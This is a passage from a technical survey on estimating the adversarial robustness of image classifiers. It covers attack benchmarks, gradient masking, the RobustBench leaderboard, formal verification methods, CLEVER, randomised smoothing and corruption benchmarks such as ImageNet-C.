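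Most of these attacks search for an input whose prediction differs from the true label y, so the published figures are usually robust accuracies rather than one minus the adversarial frequency.

### Which attacks come closest to ρ

Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound, so the best estimate for an image is the shortest distance any attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this estimate to score attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (computing scores) and backward passes (computing gradients). They converted fixed-radius attacks into minimum-distance ones by searching over ε.

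Their score, called optimality, compares two curves of robust accuracy against ε, one from the attack and one from the shortest distances found by any attack. Let R(0) be the accuracy on undisturbed images, ε₀ the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, and A the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. Then

optimality = (R(0)·ε₀ − A_attack) / (R(0)·ε₀ − A_best).

Suppose a network classifies two images correctly and their shortest known distances are 2 and 10, so ε₀ is 10. An attack that finds distances of 4 and 10 has an area of 7 under its curve, compared with 6 for the best curve. The attack's optimality is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 75%.

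Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the two self-adjusting versions of PGD scored highest, at about 97.5%, although they are fixed-radius attacks by design. DeepFool was among the weakest, with 46.8% under L∞ and at most 41% under L2 in the versions listed among the worst performers. Researchers who estimate ρ with DeepFool alone can therefore overestimate it badly.

Implementations of the same attack can also differ widely in strength. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a widely used library. The library's version restarts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet under L2, two other versions, which use different loss functions by default, scored 95.9% and 36.2%. A published robustness figure is hard to interpret without the code, the settings and the number of passes.

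No single attack reached 100%, which suggests combining them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of minimum-distance attacks from a pool of seven, adding passes wherever they raised average optimality most per pass. They chose the combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack was the comparison, at the radii that evaluators normally use:

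| Norm | Radius (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Networks where the combination found at least as many failures | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12 / 40 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| L2 | 0.5 / 3.0 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 8/255 / 4/255 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. AutoAttack remains slightly better for L∞ at the usual radius, the setting of most published work, but under L2 it can miss many adversarial examples. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3%, while the combination gave 15.5%. The combination generally used more computation than AutoAttack, which needed between about 200 and 7,000 passes depending on the network. Under L2, though, a combination with only 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks.

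The comparison also shows that rankings can change with the radius, as with the crossing curves in the previous section. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at a range of L2 radii, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

They suggest a way to save computation. Because the search gives an upper bound, more passes can only lower a network's robustness curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new network without running more passes. An attack with few passes can never justify accepting a network in this way. Even a rejection applies only to the attacks used, because a stronger attack might lower the established network's curve as well.

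Optimality has a related limit because the best curve comes from the attacks in the pool. An attack that scores 99% is close to the best of them, but all of them can be far from ρ if they fail for a common reason. Every attack in the 2026 pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate networks that make gradients uninformative.

### Gradient masking

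Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks on a network fail even though adversarial examples exist. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient of the loss is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change large enough to push pixels over a rounding threshold can still alter the prediction. Rounding therefore sharply increases the measured distance to the nearest failure, even though ρ may hardly change.

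*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. Of nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on the effect. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The paper describes three causes and how an attacker can get around each. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real network forwards but uses the gradient of a smooth approximation on the way back, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the network behaves randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If a very long computation makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables so that the gradients become usable.

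Evaluators now look for several warning signs:

- An attack with no limit on distance should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. Cinà and colleagues record this rate for every attack they test. A rate below 100% shows that the attack is failing, whatever the network's robustness.
- An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step, and success should rise with ε.
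- An attack without gradients shouldn't find failures that a gradient-based attack misses. Nor should random noise of the same size.
- Adversarial examples made for a similar, undefended network shouldn't fool the defended one more often than a direct attack does.

RobustBench records cases that fit the last two signs. One network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes its scores jump abruptly as the input changes. AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 18.5%, and a longer attack that restarted Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.4%. Another network adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network. The combined network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators also tested it on adversarial examples made for the original network.

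None of these checks can prove that an attack has found everything. The most convincing test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and depend on the designer's skill, so they are hard to use for ranking dozens of networks.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, a leaderboard built by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, runs AutoAttack on every network it accepts. It excludes networks whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, those that behave randomly and those that run an optimisation loop to make each prediction, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. The leaderboard also flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable and replaces them when someone finds a stronger attack.

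In April 2026, the leader for CIFAR-10 under L∞ at ε = 8/255 was still the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on undisturbed images. In the same table, a 2018 network that helped establish adversarial training with PGD has 44.04% robust accuracy. The leader in RobustBench's list from late 2020 had 65.87%. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy under the same norm and ε was 42.66%.

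Networks with higher AutoAttack results have appeared on both tables. MeanSparse, a method published in 2024, suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an already robust network. The table shows the robust accuracy of three networks before and after this change.

| Original network | Original, best known attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
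| CIFAR-10, ranked 1st | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 4th | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ranked 1st | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

When tested with AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to improve all three networks and would have ranked first on both datasets. Under the stronger attacks, which combined self-adjusting PGD with BPDA, all three networks did slightly worse than the originals. Suppressing small variations makes the network's response flat in places, so the apparent gain plausibly came from weaker gradients and not from the nearest failures being farther from the input. The leaderboard's automatic warnings don't catch every such case, since these AutoAttack results hadn't been flagged as potentially unreliable.

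Even the "best known" figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, and searching harder can't show how far above the true values they are. One network on the CIFAR-10 table also has a proven lower limit. AutoAttack gives it a robust accuracy of 32.64%, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Its accuracy on undisturbed images is only 44.73%.

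## Proving that no nearby input changes the prediction

An attack can show that a network is fragile at an input, but it can't show that the network is robust there. That takes a proof covering every point of the norm ball, including all the points no attack has tried. The distance r that such a proof covers is a certified radius. No failure lies within it, so r can't exceed ρ, and together with an adversarial example x′ from an attack it brackets the true value:

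r ≤ ρ(f, x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

The width of the bracket is the remaining uncertainty about ρ. If the proof reaches 0.030 and the attack succeeds at 0.031, ρ is known precisely enough for practical purposes. If the proof reaches only 0.002 and the attack still succeeds at 0.031, the proof, the attack, or both may be weak.

Upper and lower bounds for single images also give bounds on adversarial frequency. Suppose that at some ε an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of 100 images, and a verifier proves that another 55 have none. The remaining 15 are undecided, so the frequency is between 30% and 45%. Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image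 Recognition* also divides the field's methods into formal verification and adversarial testing.

Most verifiers check one radius ε at a time and return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Finding the largest certified radius means running them again at other values of ε.

### Interval propagation on a small network

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. Interval propagation does this by replacing every number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it, and calculating with the ranges.

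Take a network with two inputs and two rectified linear units, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The margin is the score of the predicted label minus the score of the other label, so the prediction holds as long as the margin is positive. At the input (1, 0) both units output 1, and the margin is 1. For an L∞ ball of radius 0.2, the calculation runs as follows:

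1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does x₁ + x₂.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the units pass them on unchanged.
4. The margin is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which proves that the prediction can't change.

For any radius ε up to 0.5, each unit outputs at least 1 − 2ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 4ε. This bound is positive when ε is below 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25.

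The true distance is twice as large. While both units are on, the margin is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, which reaches zero only when x₁ falls to 0.5. Interval propagation gives a smaller distance because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on x₂. The first unit is lowest when x₂ is as high as possible and the second when x₂ is as low as possible, so no single input minimizes both. At ε = 0.25, the calculation combines h₁ = 0.5 from the corner (0.75, 0.25) with h₂ = 0.5 from the corner (0.75, −0.25) and gets a margin of zero, although the actual margin at each corner is 0.5.

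This error recurs at every layer of a deep network, so the ranges widen until they are useless. Some researchers therefore train networks to keep these ranges narrow, which makes proofs easier to find but usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A verifier can restore the lost connection by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs instead of two numbers. In the example, both units stay on throughout any ball of radius less than 0.5, so h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. When the verifier adds them, x₂ cancels, so the margin is at least 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε. The certified radius rises to the true value of 0.5.

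This works less well when a unit is on in one part of the ball and off in another, because no single linear function then describes it. Here is a network with one input, x = 0, and a ball of radius 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

margin = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂

The margin never falls below 0.1 in the ball, a value it takes at x = 0.5. To prove that it stays positive, a verifier needs an upper bound on h₁, which lowers the margin, and a lower bound on h₂, which raises it. The best straight line above h₁ runs from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Below h₂, any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. The best choice here is a = 0.25, and then

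margin ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5(x − 0.5) = −0.15.

The proof fails, although the network is safe. Branch-and-bound avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. If h₁ is off, then x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, so the margin is at least 0.6. If h₁ is on, then h₁ = x exactly, and the line with a = 0.5 under h₂ gives a margin of at least 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so no input in the ball changes the prediction.

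| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds | −0.15 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.1 (exact) |

On a larger network, the verifier discards every case with a positive bound, splits another unit in each remaining case, and repeats until no cases are left or one yields a real counterexample. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how to carry the on/off conditions through the linear bounds efficiently. The method can also stop early, because the lowest bound among the open cases is still valid for the whole ball. Semidefinite programming typically gave the tightest bounds among methods that don't split, but Beta-CROWN certified more images in about a thousandth of the time.

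For a network with few inputs, a verifier can split the ball into smaller boxes. Halving every side gives 32 boxes for five inputs but 2³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, so verifiers for image networks mostly split units instead.

### How hard exact answers are

Splitting units can also take exponentially long, since k undecided units allow up to 2ᵏ cases. This is probably unavoidable in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a network with rectified linear units can violate a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem without taking exponential time in the worst case, and an efficient algorithm for one such problem would lead to efficient algorithms for all of them.

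The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let each input stand for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One unit is then enough to test a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

For each clause in the logic puzzle, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Other units rule out inputs between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of the clause values. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may be enormous.

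Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks, each with 300 rectified linear units. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score possible advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". Most of the properties they checked covered whole regions of the airspace, not small balls around single inputs. One required the network never to output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved several properties and found a real violation of another.

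Reluplex checked L∞ balls around five inputs to one network. For one input, it found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, so the pointwise robustness ρ lies between the two. For another, a proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, because more units switch between active and inactive inside a larger ball.

### What verifiers could solve in 2025

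An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tools had converged on linear bounds with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which grew out of *Beta-CROWN*. It had won every year since 2021, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues.

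The table gives its results on six of the sets. "Solved" counts proofs and counterexamples together.

| Problems | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Plain networks for digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
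| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |

Verification can be fast on many actual problems even if it takes exponential time in the worst case. In 2017 some of the ACAS Xu proofs took days or didn't finish, but in 2025 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools also solved all 100 problems in a set built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, similar to the puzzles in the NP-completeness proof.

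A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has by far the most parameters in the table, but its set has only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel is allowed to change. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 1/2,000 as many parameters, but they had the lowest solve rate, even at a radius of 1/255. Transformers contain operations, such as softmax, that are harder to bound with straight lines than rectified linear units. The vision transformers' accuracy on undisturbed images is about 60%.

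The solve rates aren't certified accuracies either. For the transformers and residual networks, the organisers of each set removed the images that simple linear bounds could prove robust, and for the transformers they also removed those on which a strong attack could fool the network, so the solve rates are scores on the harder cases. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these three sets, which may have favoured its tool, although every participant could see the problems in some form beforehand and tune for them.

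Verifiers can themselves have bugs. One set in the competition consists of 50 problems that each contain a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof must be wrong. The tool that came second overall reported proofs for 12 of them, and the one that came fourth reported 18. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, far more than the winner. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 proofs were false. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain this.

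Even a correct proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs on the device, because the program rounds its results. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded intermediate results differently. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

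### Dividing the margin by a slope bound

A cheaper certificate needs only the margin at x and a limit on how fast it can fall. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general form. Let c be the predicted label, let j be another label, and let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the margin between their scores. Suppose g can't change by more than L per unit of distance, which makes L a Lipschitz constant of g. Then for every change δ,

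g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L. The certified radius is the smallest g(x)/L over all other labels, each with its own L.

For a smooth function, L is the largest size of the gradient. The gradient's size is measured in the same way as the weights in the distance formulas for linear classifiers, so it depends on the norm. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, the certified radius equals the true distance because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Rectified linear units have a kink where the gradient isn't defined, but Weng and colleagues show that the result still holds if L is the largest slope in any direction.

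L is hard to find for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed a slope bound for each layer and multiplied them, which is quick and valid but very loose. In the small network with margin h₁ + h₂ − 1, a change of ε in both inputs can move x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂ by 2ε, so the first layer has a slope bound of 2. The last layer adds the outputs of two units, so its slope bound is also 2. The product is 4, which gives a certified radius of 1/4, the same as with intervals and for the same reason. The true slope of the whole network is only 2, which gives the correct radius of 1/2.

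Bounding the slope only in a ball of radius R around x helps, since the network may be steeper elsewhere. The certificate is then the smaller of g(x)/L and R, because the bound may not hold beyond R. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for such a local bound in 2017, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Another approach is to design the network so that every layer has a slope of at most 1. The product of the slope bounds is then also 1, so the margin from a single run of the network gives the certified radius.

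### CLEVER, an estimate of the slope

Weng and colleagues wanted a figure for large photograph classifiers, which were out of reach of the verifiers of 2018. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness), uses the formula above but estimates the local slope from samples:

1. Draw many random points from a ball of radius R around x, and compute the size of the gradient of g at each.
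2. Divide the points into batches and keep the largest gradient in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This is a distribution with a finite upper end, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts it for many quantities that can't exceed some limit.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as L, and report the smaller of g(x)/L and R.

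The third step matters because the largest gradient in a sample is almost always below the true maximum. The fitted curve extends past the largest sampled value to estimate where the maximum would be if the pattern continued.

The score can be computed without running an attack, including for networks such as ResNet and Inception-v3. In the experiments, it broadly agreed with the distances that strong attacks found. Weng and colleagues also found that two defences they tested improved the score.

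The score isn't a certified radius. A proof needs an L that is at least as large as the true slope, and a sample can't guarantee that. Suppose the slope is at most 1 in nearly all of the ball but 10 in a region that makes up one millionth of its volume. With 100,000 random points, the chance that none lands in that region is about 90%. The batch maxima then miss the steeper slope, the fit puts L near 1, and the score is up to ten times too large to be a safe lower bound. A score that exceeds the distance of a known adversarial example is certainly too large, but a score that doesn't exceed it can be too large as well.

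In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow objected that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. He showed that the estimate fails completely for a network that masks its gradients by rounding its inputs. All the sampled gradients are zero, so the estimated slope is zero and CLEVER reports the largest value it can. CLEVER was meant to avoid the weaknesses of attacks, but gradient masking makes a network look more robust than it is under either method.

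CLEVER's designers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They proposed computing the gradients with BPDA, the technique attackers use against such networks, and demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. Their theorem also doesn't cover rounding, because a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

The reply repairs the score for networks whose rounding step the evaluator knows about and can approximate, but it does not answer the general objection. Someone still has to notice that the gradients are misleading and choose a good substitute, as an adaptive attack also requires. Unlike a successful attack, which produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, a high CLEVER score provides nothing to verify. The score is best used as a rough guide to which of several similar networks is more robust.

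### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for large networks by replacing any classifier f with a new classifier, g. To classify an input, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact radius of the guarantee.

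Let p be the probability that f gives the top label under this noise. If p is greater than one half, the vote can't change within the L2 radius

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

This holds because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f must assign each label at similar rates on both. If the input moves by δ, the top label's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), a limit that a flat decision boundary attains, as a later section shows. This limit reaches one half at ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p), so the top label keeps its majority for any smaller shift.

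With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16 at p = 0.99, 0.64 at p = 0.9, and 0.13 at p = 0.6. The proof doesn't depend on the size or structure of f, so it also applies to a network with a billion parameters. No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because within any larger radius the vote of some classifier with the same p changes.

### How many votes a proof needs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their standard procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label as the candidate for the top label. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies to get a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 99% of those copies get the top label, calculating the certified radius from this bound instead of the observed share reduces it by only about 1.5%.

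The cost is much greater when the vote is unanimous. If all n votes agree, the largest p that the data can support at 99.9% confidence is the one for which n agreeing votes would have a probability of 0.001:

pⁿ = 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/n).

For n = 100,000 this gives p ≈ 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.8, so no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the voting classifier is at that image. A classifier that always gives the same label has p = 1 and an infinite true radius, but no finite number of votes is enough to prove it.

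| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

The last row costs ten times as much computation as the row above it and extends the radius by about 14%. A larger σ is the only practical way to certify much greater distances, but it makes the noisy images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured the exchange on ImageNet, with networks that they had trained on noisy images:

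| σ | Accuracy on undisturbed images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

With σ = 0.25, the limit of 3.8σ is about 0.95, so the network in the first row has zero certified accuracy at radius 1, regardless of how its votes are split.

These certificates are also probabilistic, unlike a verifier's. Each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so as many as ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images would be unsurprising.

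### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The certified radius is a lower bound on the pointwise robustness of the voting classifier g, not of the original network f, which can have adversarial examples very close to the input.

For instance, let f take a single number and return label A for every input except those between 0.01 and 0.0225, which get label B. At x = 0, the nearest failure of f is 0.01 away. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, about 1% of draws land in the strip labelled B, so p is 0.99 and the certified radius of g is 1.16. This radius is more than a hundred times the distance to f's nearest failure because g returns the majority label over noisy draws, and the strip is too narrow to change that majority.

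An organisation that certifies g but deploys f because f is faster therefore has no guarantee. Deploying g requires running the network many times for each prediction. The program that runs g uses only a sample of the votes, so when the vote is close it may return the wrong label or, in the version by Cohen and colleagues, no label.

The guarantee is also specific to L2, and its radius shrinks by a factor of √n when converted to L∞, where n is the number of values in the input. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.0013, a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

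### Certified accuracies

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 to 71%, from 49% in 2019. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and gave the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. This avoids having to train one network to classify very noisy images, which is hard. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model itself as the classifier. On CIFAR-10, they reported certified accuracies above 80% at an L2 radius of 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5.

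Certified accuracy is much lower under L∞. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, it is about 40% for a 2022 network by Zhang, Jiang, He and Wang, built so that its slope can't exceed 1. The best robust accuracy measured with attacks at the same radius is 73.71%, for the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the restrictions a network must meet to be certified, since the 2022 network classifies only about 55% of undisturbed images correctly. The rest is harder to explain without a tight proof for the Bartoldson network, which has far more parameters than the residual networks in the 2025 competition.

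Smoothing doesn't fill this gap. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of about 2.3/255, and guaranteeing 8/255 this way would require an L2 radius of 1.74. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, certifying that radius would take a σ of at least about 0.46, and noise that strong hides much of what distinguishes one small photograph from another.

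## Accuracy and failure probability under random noise

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to prove that a smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same within some distance of an input. Most tests with noise have the simpler aim of measuring how often a network is wrong when its inputs are randomly perturbed.

### Averaging over inputs and over noise

An experimenter measures noise accuracy by adding a random disturbance δ to each input in a labelled test set and counting the correct predictions. The disturbance comes from a stated distribution, such as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. In symbols,

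noise accuracy = Pr[f(x + δ) = y],

where both the labelled input (x, y) and the disturbance δ are random. The per-input failure probability keeps the input fixed, so only the disturbance is random:

p(x) = Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ y].

Probabilistic robustness at x is 1 − p(x). Drawing an input and a disturbance together is the same as drawing the input first and the disturbance second. Noise accuracy is therefore the average of probabilistic robustness over the inputs:

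noise accuracy = 1 − E[p(x)].

The average failure probability under random noise doesn't depend on how the failures are spread over the inputs. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time on each of 1,000 inputs has the same average as a model that always fails on ten of them and never fails on the other 990.

| | Every input fails 1% of the time | Ten inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noise accuracy | 99% | 99% |
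| Inputs expected to fail on both of two draws | 0.1 | 10 |
| Accuracy by majority vote over three draws | 99.97% | 99% |

If the noise is independent from frame to frame, taking the majority prediction over three camera images would correct nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the second model's.

One extra draw per input is enough to tell the two models apart. The share of inputs that fail on both draws estimates the average of p(x)², and subtracting the square of the average failure probability gives the variance of p(x). Measuring p(x) for a single input takes many more draws.

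### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of draws in which the prediction differs from the prediction without noise, f(x), whatever the true label is. It can be high even when noise doesn't change the accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 920 of 1,000 images correctly. Noise turns 30 correct predictions into errors, corrects 30 errors and moves 10 images from one wrong label to another. The noise accuracy is still 92%, but the flip rate is 7%.

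A network can also lose less accuracy under noise than another and still be wrong more often. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Noise lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.38% to 91.31%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 84.38% to 84.15%, but was still about seven points lower than the ordinary network's under noise.

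In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues average probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. For those images, a prediction under noise is correct exactly when it is unchanged, so the mismatch between the paper's formula and its description doesn't affect the score. Because the score leaves out all other images, it isn't accuracy under noise. One network scores 99.63% although its accuracy on undisturbed images is 83.83%.

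In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-P to measure how often a network's prediction changes along short sequences of slightly changing images. For gradual changes, such as a slow rotation, they compare the predictions on consecutive frames. For noise, they compare the prediction on each frame with the prediction on the first.

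### ImageNet-C

Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas fog, blur and image compression change neighbouring pixels together. The same 2019 paper introduced ImageNet-C to test such disturbances. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- three kinds of noise, one of them Gaussian;
- four kinds of blur;
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

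Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Researchers are supposed to use these images only for testing, so that the results measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

The summary score, mean corruption error, is the average of 15 ratios, one for each corruption. Each ratio is the sum of the network's error rates at the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's total keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. Suppose AlexNet's average error is 90% on one corruption and 60% on another, while a newer network's is 45% on both. The ratios are 50% and 75%, and their mean is 62.5%.

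A low score may only reflect better accuracy on uncorrupted images, so a second version of the score first subtracts each network's error on those images. If that error is 45% for AlexNet and 25% for the newer network, the ratios become 20/45 = 44% and 20/15 = 133%. The second corruption lowers the newer network's accuracy more than AlexNet's (20 points versus 15), although the newer network still makes fewer errors.

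Everyone tests on the same stored images, which makes results easy to compare. But the collection holds only one version of each image per corruption and severity, so it can't be used to estimate how often a network would fail on a particular image under fresh noise. It also gives fog and JPEG compression equal weight, although a given camera's images may often contain one and never the other. The score therefore allows a broad comparison between networks but isn't a failure rate for any particular use.

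### A bound on the error over a data set

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) bounds the error that noise causes over a whole data set. The error is measured by the mean squared error for networks that predict a number and by a Brier score for classifiers. This Brier score is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector that has 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere, averaged over the inputs. The factor of one half means that a maximally wrong prediction scores 1.

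For a noise level σ, their measure is the smallest θ such that the error stays at or below θ in at least 95% of noise draws. They approximate it by simulation. A second formula replaces the true value with the network's prediction without noise, so it measures how much noise changes the prediction instead of the error.

The noise in each numerical feature is proportional to that feature's spread, so at σ = 1 the noise is as large as the natural variation. Categorical features such as gender receive no noise, because changing one would alter what the record means.

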